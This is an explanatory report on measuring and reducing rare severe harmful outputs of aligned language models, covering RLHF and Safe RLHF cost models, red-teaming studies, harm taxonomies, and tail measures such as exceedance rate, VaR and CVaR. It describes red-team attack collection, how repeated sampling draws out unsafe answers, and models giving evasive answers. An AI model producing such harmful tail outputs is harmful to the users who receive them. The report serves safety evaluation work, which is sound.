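# Rare severe outputs of aligned language models: how tail risk is measured, reduced and spread across harm categories

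## What are harm categories and harm scores, and where does the spread in scores come from?

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, including harmful ones. Developers then align the model through further training meant to make it helpful and keep it from giving harmful answers. An aligned model refuses most requests for things like a poison recipe, and its answers are harmless on average, but a few can still be very harmful. This report covers how researchers measure those few answers, which training methods reduce them, and whether they are more common for some kinds of harm than others.

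Such answers matter because even rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query language models billions of times a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes. At a billion answers a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily.

A harm score is a number that a trained model or a judge assigns to an answer. Higher means more harmful here, so readers have to reverse the sign of published scores where higher means less harmful. A harm category is a label for the kind of harm a prompt is meant to elicit, such as privacy violation or self-harm.

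### Human feedback and red teaming

The standard approach to alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on high-quality human answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give the preferred answer a higher reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model,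 the version from before this step.

To find out what a model still gets wrong, testers red-team it: they write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers on four types of model, each in three sizes:

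- a plain language model
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, which generated sixteen answers and showed only the two that scored as least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types stayed about as hard to attack at every size. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at any size, though they tended to resist attacks by giving evasive answers.

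The study also used an early worst-case statistic. A preference model scored each answer for harmlessness, and the study recorded the lowest score in each conversation. With the sign reversed, this is the highest harm score the attacker elicited. A minimum can only fall or stay the same as answers are added, so longer conversations with the same model tend to look worse, and the conversations in this study varied in length, mostly from one to four turns. The study also left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers decide what it meant. About 50 of them carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data depend heavily on what a small number of people thought to try.

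### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward, but the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for keeping the two judgements separate. Crowdworkers ranked the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The group trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model produces the harm score.

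The cost model's training objective has two parts. One pushes the cost of the more harmful answer in a pair above the cost of the less harmful one. The other pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero is therefore the cost of an imaginary borderline answer, and σ(cost) is the model's estimate of the probability that people would call an answer more harmful than the borderline one.

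A cost of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% that an answer is harmful, and a cost of 10 to more than 99.99%, but the second answer is not necessarily twice as damaging as the first. A very high cost can mean that the model is nearly certain an answer is harmful, even if the harm is not catastrophic. The model also makes mistakes. The version that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe and agreed with the human ranking on 70.44% of pairs.

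What the group wanted from training was the highest possible average reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] \le -d$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer sampled from the model with parameters θ, *R* is the reward and *C* is the cost. Both expectations are taken over both prompts and answers. The threshold −d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two, so the later rounds required answers to be safe by some margin on average.

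The algorithm enforces this expected-cost constraint with a multiplier λ, a weight on cost that changes during training. λ grows while a running average of the cost is above the threshold, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and shrinks once the average falls below it. Because the updates to λ depend only on this average, they don't take into account how the costs are distributed.

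On the group's own evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Later papers mostly accept the framework but dispute the constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) objects that a limit on expected cost guarantees nothing about the tail, the most harmful end of the distribution of scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF also lacks any formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its safety constraint. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the formulation but also requires every version of the model run during training, including exploratory ones, to meet all the harmlessness constraints.

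### Classifiers and language-model judges

Harm scores can come from a cost model or from a moderation classifier, the kind of tool that websites use to filter text. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two well-known moderation classifiers. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text on eight dimensions, including threat and insult. OpenAI's Moderation API flags a text if its score in any of seven categories passes a preset threshold.

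Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. It labels a dangerous question and its answer as safe if the answer defuses the danger, whereas a filter that evaluates each text separately might reject the question.

The third option is to ask a strong language model. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of their harm categories and two answers to the same question, and asked it to score each answer from 0 to 10, with unsafe answers below 5. Higher scores mean less harm, so the scale must be reversed to measure harm. They also told GPT-4 to expect extra helpful information from answers that are already safe, so the upper half of the scale mixes harm with usefulness.

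The group then converted the pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An Elo rating reflects how often one model's answer beats another's, but doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were. Judges can also disagree with one another and with people, so a harm score always depends on the scorer.

### The category lists

Dai and colleagues took their harm categories from BeaverTails, a sister project at Peking University, so the two works share one list of 14:

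- Hate Speech, Offensive Language: hostility towards groups of people, and vulgar insults
- Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice: unfair treatment and crude generalisations
- Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement: attacks and threats, and help or encouragement for them
- Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft: bribery, embezzlement and taking what belongs to others
- Privacy Violation: getting at or revealing people's private information
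- Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance: drug misuse and illicit arms
- Non-Violent Unethical Behavior: lying, cheating and similar wrongs
- Sexually Explicit, Adult Content: depictions of sex and other adult themes
- Controversial Topics, Politics: divisive issues and ideologies
- Misinformation Regarding Ethics, Laws, and Safety: false or misleading claims on these subjects
- Terrorism, Organized Crime: material linked to terrorist or criminal groups
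- Self-Harm: injuring oneself, or encouragement to do so
- Animal Abuse: cruelty to animals
- Child Abuse: physical, emotional or sexual mistreatment of children

Safe RLHF's list of harm categories does not include "physical harm" or "pornography". The closest categories are violence, whose description begins with physical harm or threats, and sexually explicit content. Any breakdown of Safe RLHF results into "physical harm" and "pornography" therefore uses labels from outside the list.

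The Safe RLHF evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, held-out prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Wachi and colleagues reused the study's red-teaming prompts to test safety and count 83 of them. Even if these were split equally across the 14 categories, each category would have about six prompts, and one more bad answer would raise its failure rate by about 17 percentage points.

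BeaverTails contains 333,963 annotated question–answer pairs from 16,851 prompts, many of which derive from the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues. For testing, Ji and colleagues used a separate set of 140 prompts, ten per category. The categories overlap, and one pair can carry several labels. The hate speech label, for instance, has a correlation of 0.408 with the discrimination label. The violence label also correlates with "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior". BeaverTails attributes this to the breadth of the violence label, which also covers incitement and detailed help with crimes that need no physical force.

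A successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), labels 265,000 question–answer pairs in 19 finer categories. Physical Harm now has its own category, alongside others such as Violence, Cybercrime and Mental Manipulation. The categories still overlap. Economic Crime and White-Collar Crime have a correlation of 0.55, and the group reports a trade-off between making categories finer and keeping them separate.

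PKU-SafeRLHF also grades each unsafe pair on how bad the harm would be, which a cost model does not do directly:

| Severity level | Definition | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Usually breaks the law; serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups; needs government or professional intervention | 72.5% |
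| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm, often to groups; needs national or international resources | 14% |

The same category name can also cover different harms in different taxonomies. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a taxonomy called CatQA, which has 11 categories with five subcategories each. Its "physical harm" category includes self-harm, assault, the handling of hazardous materials, unsafe practices and weapon making. BeaverTails has one category for self-harm and another for weapons and drugs, while assault would fall under violence. Pornography in CatQA is one of five subcategories of adult content, alongside erotic text and adult-themed humour. If two studies find that physical harm is hard to reduce through training, one result could therefore be about assault and the other about suicide.

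### Different prompts and repeated answers

Harm scores vary because some prompts are more dangerous than others, and because the model picks its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful instructions on the next. For example, suppose a tester gives two imaginary models, A and B, the same four prompts, samples four answers per prompt from each model, and scores the answers with a cost model, where a score above zero means the answer is unsafe.

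| Prompt | A, 1st answer | A, 2nd | A, 3rd | A, 4th | B, 1st answer | B, 2nd | B, 3rd | B, 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4 | **7** | −6 |
| 2 | −6 | −5 | −5 | −4 | **8** | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −4 | **9** |
| 4 | **7** | **8** | **9** | **8** | −5 | **8** | −5 | −5 |

The two models have identical sets of 16 scores when pooled across prompts, each with an average of −1.75 and four unsafe answers, so no summary of the pooled scores can distinguish them. But all four of model A's unsafe answers are to the same prompt, while model B gives one unsafe answer to each of the four prompts.

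A standard identity separates the two sources. The variance of the cost is the variance of the prompts' averages plus the average variance within a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x)\big]$$

The total spread in scores is about 32.2 for both models. Differences between prompts account for 31.7 of it in model A but only 0.03 in model B, where nearly all the rest is random variation among responses to the same prompt.

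The two models need different remedies. A filter that catches prompt 4 would make model A safe on this set but leave model B with three prompts that still fail. A user who keeps repeating a question to model B will probably get an unsafe answer. If each answer has a one-in-four chance of being unsafe, asking four times gives a 68% chance of at least one unsafe answer.

Published tail measures address different kinds of spread. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates query risk, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead defines the tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts, so the same model can have a short tail on one set of prompts and a long one on another.

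Older studies also sampled repeatedly, mostly to gather training data. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two answers per turn because model responses are random, which doubled the chances of catching a harmful one. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt for annotation. They started from Alpaca-7B partly because it gives both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt.

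But Dai and colleagues plotted reward and cost on the evaluation set using greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces one fixed answer per prompt. Their plots can therefore show spread only across prompts. Under greedy search, Model A would probably still fail on prompt 4. Model B might well answer all four prompts safely, even though users get an unsafe answer a quarter of the time with ordinary sampling.

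## Why is a lower average harm score not enough?

### Safe answers can offset unsafe ones

Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs and unsafe answers positive costs, so the safe answers can cancel out the unsafe ones in an average. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 answers have a cost of −2 and the other five have a cost of +10. The mean is (95 × −2 + 5 × 10) / 100 = −1.4, so the model meets a mean cost limit of 0 even though 5% of its answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this cancelling effect "safety compensation".

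A model can pass this way while giving many unsafe answers. If every unsafe answer scores +u and every safe one scores −s, the model meets the rule as long as the unsafe share is at most s/(s + u). In the example, that is 2/12, or about 17%. If more training moves the safe answers from −2 to −10, the model could still pass with half of its answers unsafe at +10. A stricter limit of −3, which Safe RLHF used in its later rounds, would still allow 35% of answers to be unsafe.

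Lowering a safe answer's score from −2 to −10 makes almost no practical difference. According to the cost model, its chance of being more harmful than the borderline answer falls from about 12% to almost zero. A drop from +4 to −4 lowers the mean by the same amount, but it cuts that chance from 98% to 2%.

Peng and colleagues call a model "expected safe" on a set of prompts if its mean cost is at most 0, and "critically safe" if every answer it can give to them has a cost of at most 0. They picked prompts on which the starting model's mean cost was already below the limit, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the expected-cost constraint didn't make the model safer, because the constraint was already met and the algorithm could mainly optimise for helpfulness. In the last training steps, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe. Only a few were unsafe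 under the group's own method, rectified policy optimisation, which penalises positive costs and ignores negative ones.

The group chose those prompts to create the problem, so the experiment can't tell us how common it is. Their results on the ordinary PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts are more representative:

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% |
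| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise alignment | −8.32 | 19.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified policy optimisation | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning on instructions only | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Stepwise alignment | 4.12 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified policy optimisation | −12.43 | 8.5% |

For each starting model, a lower mean goes with fewer unsafe answers, so the mean is a decent guide to which model is safer. But even a mean that seems well within the safe range can hide many unsafe answers. At a mean of −12.50, nearly one answer in ten is unsafe. The cost model that produced these figures also guided training in Safe RLHF and rectified policy optimisation, so the figures may make those two methods look safer than they are.

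### Rare harm fits under a low average even without negative scores

One fix is to count every negative cost as zero. The mean in the first example then becomes 0.5, and the model fails the rule. If the mean of these clipped costs has to be exactly zero, every answer has to be safe, but any limit above zero still allows rare, serious harm.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this in a short proposition. Let Z be a harm score that is never negative, μ the limit on its mean, τ a level of harm that nobody should accept, and α a share of cases between 0 and 1. Suppose τ is larger than μ, and ατ is smaller than μ. Then some Z satisfies both

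$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \mu \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}(Z > \tau) \ge \alpha$$

The proof constructs one by letting Z equal τ + η with probability α and 0 otherwise, where η is positive and small enough that α(τ + η) ≤ μ. Such an η exists because ατ < μ. The mean of Z is α(τ + η), which is within the limit, and Z exceeds τ with probability α.

For example, if harm is 1.5 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, its mean is only 0.075, but it exceeds 1 in 5% of cases.

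The condition that ατ must be smaller than μ matters because a mean puts some limit on the tail when scores can't be negative. By Markov's inequality, the chance that Z exceeds τ is at most the mean divided by τ, so a mean of 0.075 guarantees that at most 7.5% of cases exceed 1. That guarantee is too loose to be much use for rare failures. A developer who knew only the mean would need it to be at most 0.000001 to be sure that no more than one answer in a million exceeds 1. The mean also doesn't separate frequency from severity. A harm of 75 in one case out of a thousand and a harm of 75,000 in one case out of a million both give a mean of 0.075.

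Measured scores follow a similar pattern. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, an open model already trained to follow instructions, on 5,000 question-answer pairs that BeaverTails labels safe. The fine-tuned model then answered 700 harmful prompts, and a moderation classifier gave each answer a probability of harm. A percentile in this table is the score that the given percentage of answers doesn't exceed.

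| Qwen-3.5-4B | Share above 0.4 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 43.0% | 0.248 | 0.365 | 0.531 | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.938 |
| After | 35.0% | 0.164 | 0.296 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 |

The typical answer became safer, but the highest harm scores rose. Interpolating between the published percentiles suggests that the mean fell by about 0.04, so anyone who looked only at the mean, the median or the share of scores above 0.4 would have reported an improvement.

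This is a small effect in one model, and the 99th percentile depends on about seven answers. The fine-tuning was also a weak form of alignment. In the other two models in the study, the same procedure raised even the share of answers scoring above 0.4, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a rare failure means at scale

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, describes safety as "a long-tail issue", in which even very infrequent cases cause noticeable problems. If each query has probability ε of producing a harmful answer and users send n queries a day, the expected number of harmful answers a day is nε. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million gives an expected one harmful answer a day.

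That doesn't mean a failure is certain every day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* approximates this expression as nε, which equals 1 here. But nε is the expected number of failures per day, which is close to the probability of at least one failure only when nε is small. About 37% of days have no failures, and some have two or more. Over three days, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95%. To keep the daily chance below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

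The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, though the expected count doesn't require this. If a prompt that defeats the model's training spreads on social media, many failures will happen together, and there will be more days with few or no failures and some days with far more.

A mean harm score barely changes when rare failures become much more common. Suppose a harmful answer scores 20 points more than an ordinary one. If the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the mean rises by about 0.002 points, while the expected number of failures per million queries rises from 1 to 100.

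Small samples can give the wrong ranking of models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful queries. With one greedily decoded answer per query, each model answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. With modest numbers of random samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to fewer queries than Qwen, but the order reversed past 1,000 samples per query. After 10,000 samples per query, Llama had done so for 74.0% of the queries and Qwen for 63.9%.

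### The case for expected harm

A good objection is that the mean would already give rare severe events the right weight if scores measured the true severity of each answer and harms simply added up. Expected total harm over n answers would then be n times the mean, so the model with the lower mean would do less damage on average.

Suppose one model causes one harm of size 1 in every thousand answers, and another causes one harm of size 1,000 in every million. Both have a mean harm of 0.001 per answer, so each does about a million units of harm over a billion answers. The second model's total is less predictable, but if failures are independent, its standard deviation is only about 3% of the total. On the view that only total harm matters, people who prefer the first model have to explain why a thousand small harms are better than one harm a thousand times as bad.

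In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao makes a more general version of this argument about moral choices. Zhao says the usual arguments for maximising expected value fail to support it over risk-averse approaches. Zhao argues instead that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer every choice to have the highest expected value. To the extent that this preference should guide each single choice, Zhao concludes, we should maximise expected value each time. Releasing a model that will answer billions of queries looks a lot like choosing such a series.

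Focusing on the tail can also do damage if developers then neglect common harms. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts a single incident in which an AI medical adviser gives fatal advice with the much milder but widespread harm to learning when most students use ChatGPT for homework. Subtly biased answers to millions of people every day could add up to a large effect on society, but rare, sensational harms often get more public attention. The paper concludes that risk management has to account for both frequency and severity, though it doesn't try to measure how often the harms occur.

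A model with a lower average harm score, or cost, can still have a worse tail. One model in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* was trained with extra weight on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst share of answers. It had a higher mean cost than a Safe RLHF model but a lower cost in the tail, and 97% of its answers were safe, compared with 93% for the Safe RLHF model. If cost were a true measure of harm, the Safe RLHF model would still be the better one, because its mean cost is lower.

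### Where real scores and real harms depart from that case

The harm scores in use are far from measuring true severity. The clearest problem is that some can be negative, so a very polite refusal to one user offsets a poison recipe given to another in the average, even though the refusal does nothing to undo that harm. Clipping scores at zero removes this error, but others remain.

Many harm scales have a maximum score, so an average can hide differences between the most severe harms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate a computer for a user, rates harm from 0 to 100. A minor inconvenience gets 25, and irreversible damage or a critical security violation gets 100. Permanently losing one person's holiday photos and wiping a hospital's records could each score 100, the same as four minor inconveniences combined. Averaging only the worst answers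 has the same problem because it uses the same capped scores. Raising the maximum could change either average, but not the share of answers that score at least 100.

Harm scores may also be badly calibrated, so that the same score represents different amounts of harm. In a pilot study for *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific knowledge, experts agreed poorly when they gave each answer a single harm score. *SciHazard* attributes this to experts implicitly weighing both how easily someone could carry out the instructions and how much new risk the instructions would create. An answer can rate high on only one of these if it gives detailed steps for something not very dangerous, or explains the theory of an extreme weapon without working parameters.

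*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested nearly 20 widely used automatic harm metrics and judges and found most of them far from fully reliable. Language-model judges had particular trouble with answers that agree to help but offer nothing useful. Some older metrics that compare an answer's wording with reference texts did better than language-model judges on fine distinctions.

Many scorers learn from human judgements, which can be wrong. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. They also cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Averaging many judgements tends to cancel out independent mistakes but not shared ones, and Casper and colleagues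 note that errors can be correlated between annotators.

Tail measures can't correct bad scores, but some of them work with less precise scores than a mean requires. A mean represents total harm only if an answer with twice the score is twice as harmful. Counting the answers above a threshold only requires a scorer to put each answer on the correct side of it. That is still hard, but people can often agree that an answer is dangerous without agreeing on how many insults would be equally harmful. Severity levels don't settle that question either. For example, the "moderate" level that Ji and colleagues define in PKU-SafeRLHF covers harms from noticeable damage to a person up to death.

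Adding up harm scores can miss a difference between many small harms and one severe harm, even if every answer is scored perfectly. When a model gives a thousand people slightly bad advice, their complaints may lead its developer to fix it before it misleads the next thousand. If a single answer helps someone cause irreversible damage, fixing the model afterwards can't undo it. In principle, a severity score could include everything that follows from an answer, but a scorer that sees only the prompt and the answer can't know what follows.

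People may have a duty to keep failures below a certain rate, whatever the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how hard it is for a theory of choice under uncertainty to account for constraints on what a person may do and for the moral significance of imposing risks on others. Some philosophers also hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life. If they are right, no single average can combine the two harms.

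A developer can also take on such a duty by making a promise. If it has promised a hospital at most one dangerous answer in 100,000, two dangerous answers break the promise, however harmless the other 99,998 are. A limit on how often harm passes a threshold expresses that duty directly, and Entesari and Fazlyab base their training method, chance-constrained fine-tuning, on such a limit. But under such a limit, an answer just over the threshold counts the same as a catastrophe, so the limit can't replace a measure of severity.

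### Less variance is different from a smaller tail

Rare harmful answers are outliers, but a model whose harm scores vary less is not necessarily safer. Variance measures spread around the mean in both directions, so it can fall without the model becoming safer and rise without it becoming more dangerous. For example, a model that gives an equally harmful answer every time has zero variance.

The example of 100 answers shows the other possibilities:

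| Costs | Mean | Variance | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 at −2, 5 at +10 | −1.4 | 6.84 | 5% |
| 95 at −6, 5 at +10 | −5.2 | 12.16 | 5% |
| 95 at −1, 5 at +10 | −0.45 | 5.75 | 5% |
| 99 at −2, 1 at +10 | −1.88 | 1.43 | 1% |
| 100 at +8 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the safe answers' harm scores from −2 to −6 makes them safer but nearly doubles the variance, because it moves them further from the unsafe answers. Raising them to −1 makes them slightly worse and reduces the variance. The five unsafe answers stay the same in both cases. The fourth row is the only one where the variance falls because there are fewer harmful answers.

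Similarly, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of Qwen-3.5-4B's scores widened from 0.283 to 0.340 after safety fine-tuning, because the 25th percentile fell by 0.084 and the 75th by only 0.027. Someone who wanted a narrow spread would count that as a setback, even though both percentiles fell. The worst scores also increased, but the gap doesn't measure that change because it happened above the 75th percentile.

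## What do boxplots and tail measures show that an average hides?

### How to build and read a boxplot

The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is the height of the box in a boxplot, a small drawing that summarises a set of scores. To make one, sort the scores and find the first quartile (Q1, the 25th percentile), the median and the third quartile (Q3, the 75th percentile). The box runs from Q1 to Q3, with a line at the median, so it covers the middle half of the scores. Its height is the interquartile range (IQR). The usual convention then sets a fence on each side:

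$$\text{lower fence} = Q_1 - 1.5 \times \mathrm{IQR}, \qquad \text{upper fence} = Q_3 + 1.5 \times \mathrm{IQR}$$

A line called a whisker runs from each end of the box to the furthest score inside the fence. Every score outside the fences gets its own dot, usually called an outlier. Some plots run the whiskers to the minimum and maximum instead, so it's worth checking the caption.

John Tukey, who popularised the boxplot, called points between 1.5 and 3 IQRs from the box "outside" and points beyond that "far out", but he did not explicitly label either kind as outliers (Gang, Lin and Tong, 2025, *Unifying Boxplots*).

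A study can put boxplots side by side, one for each combination of harm category and model. In the invented example below, a cost model scores 40 answers for each of four boxes, and unsafe answers again score above zero.

| Category and model | Q1 | Median | Q3 | Top of upper whisker | Dots above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, reference model | −2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | none |
| Privacy, trained model | −9 | −8 | −7 | −5 | 6 and 9 |
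| Violence, reference model | −2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | none |
| Violence, trained model | −6 | −3 | 1 | 8 | none |

Training lowered the highest cost score for privacy from 12 to 9 and the number of unsafe answers from at least 20 to two, although the new dots in the boxplot could suggest that privacy got worse. The dots appeared because the box became narrower, which moved the upper fence from 13 down to −4. The trained model has no dots for violence, but Q3 is above zero, so at least a quarter of its answers there are unsafe. A dot means that a score is unusual for that box, and whether the score is dangerous depends on how it compares with the threshold for harm.

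### Two models with the same average

In another example, each answer from two imaginary models gets a harm score from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.1 on all 20 of its answers. Model B scores 0 on 18 answers and 1 on the other two, so both models have a mean of 0.1.

Model A's boxplot is a flat line at 0.1. Model B's box is also a flat line, at 0, because Q1, the median and Q3 are all 0. Its IQR is therefore 0, so both fences are at 0 and the two answers that scored 1 appear as outliers. The average of the worst 10% of answers is 0.1 for model A and 1 for model B.

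The boxplot makes the difference between the models easy to see, but it can hide one of model B's two very harmful answers. Their dots are at the same height, so they overlap and look like one unless the software shifts them sideways.

### Where boxplots fail

Most of Model B's scores are zero, which is typical of a well-aligned model. If at least three-quarters of the scores are identical and the rest are higher, the box has no height and all the higher scores are plotted as outliers. An answer that scored 0.01 would get the same kind of dot as one that scored 1.

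When the IQR is zero, Gang and colleagues suggest measuring spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. For model B this measure is also zero, because 18 of its 20 scores equal the median.

A boxplot's fences can also hide a bad tail. Using Entesari and Fazlyab's percentiles for Qwen-3.5-4B, the upper fence before safety fine-tuning is 0.531 + 1.5 × 0.283 ≈ 0.956, so a boxplot would show higher scores as dots. After fine-tuning, the fence would be 0.504 + 1.5 × 0.340 = 1.014. The classifier's scores can't exceed 1, so no answer could be plotted as an outlier, even though the 95th and 99th percentiles had both risen.

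The number of dots also depends on the number of scores. According to Gang and colleagues, about 0.7% of normally distributed scores fall outside the fences. That is about six dots for 901 scores and 35 for 5,000, even with nothing unusual in the data. Harm scores tend to have a long upper tail, which produces more dots. Gang and colleagues also drew samples from a right-skewed distribution (chi-square with ten degrees of freedom) without adding outliers. About 1.9% of that distribution lies above the upper fence, so 5,000 draws would produce nearly 100 dots.

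Their remedy is to widen the fences as the sample grows and fit them to the shape of the data. With the right shape, two of their adjusted boxplots flagged no points in the skewed samples. This is sensible for finding faulty measurements but less so for finding harm, because a recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous if the model's score distribution made such an answer predictable.

On an ordinal scale, a one-point change in a quartile can change which answers a boxplot marks as outliers. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (catastrophic), and the lower and upper quartiles are both 1. Every answer rated 2 or more is then an outlier. If the upper quartile rises to 2, the upper fence rises to 3.5, and answers rated 2 or 3 are no longer outliers. Computing the fences also involves subtracting ratings, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from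 4 to 5, and few judges' instructions support that assumption.

Small categories, such as the ten-prompt ones in the BeaverTails test set, are the most common problem in harm breakdowns. With so few answers, a small change in one score can turn a boxplot's long whisker into a short one with an outlier. Suppose nine answers in a category score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the tenth scores highest. With the most common way of computing quartiles, the upper fence is 0.55. If the tenth answer scores 0.54, the whisker reaches 0.54, but if it scores 0.56, the whisker ends at 0.35 and the tenth answer appears as a dot above it.

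Ten prompts can also miss a problem. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 10% of the prompts someone could write for a category, ten prompts chosen at random will produce no unsafe answers about 35% of the time.

### Exceedance rate, value at risk and conditional value at risk

Tail measures replace the drawing with a number. In what follows, *Z* is the harm score of a random answer.

The exceedance rate is the simplest. It is the probability that a score is above a threshold τ:

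$$\text{exceedance rate} = \mathbb{P}(Z > \tau)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the share of outputs above the threshold is 0% for model A and 10% for model B. With a threshold of 0.05, it is 100% for model A and still 10% for model B. The threshold determines which model seems safer, so researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

Value at risk (VaR) starts from a share of answers instead of a threshold. VaR at level α is the lowest score that at least a share α of the answers do not exceed:

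$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

Model A's VaR is 0.1 at every level. Model B's VaR is 0 at 90%, because exactly 90% of its answers score 0, but it is 1 at 95%. Model B therefore looks safer than A at 90% and far more dangerous at 95%. If the two bad answers scored 1,000 instead of 1, Model B's VaR at 90% would still be 0.

Value-at-risk (VaR) comes from finance, where regulators wrote it into their rules. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, object that VaR can jump when the confidence level changes slightly and that it doesn't show how bad the losses beyond it are.

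Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is their alternative. It is the average score among the worst 1 − α of answers, or equivalently the average of all the VaRs above level α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_q(Z)\,dq$$

At the 90% level, CVaR is the average score of the worst two answers out of 20, which is 0.1 for model A and 1 for model B. At the 80% level, it is the average of the worst four. For model B, two of those score 1 and two score 0, so its CVaR is 0.5.

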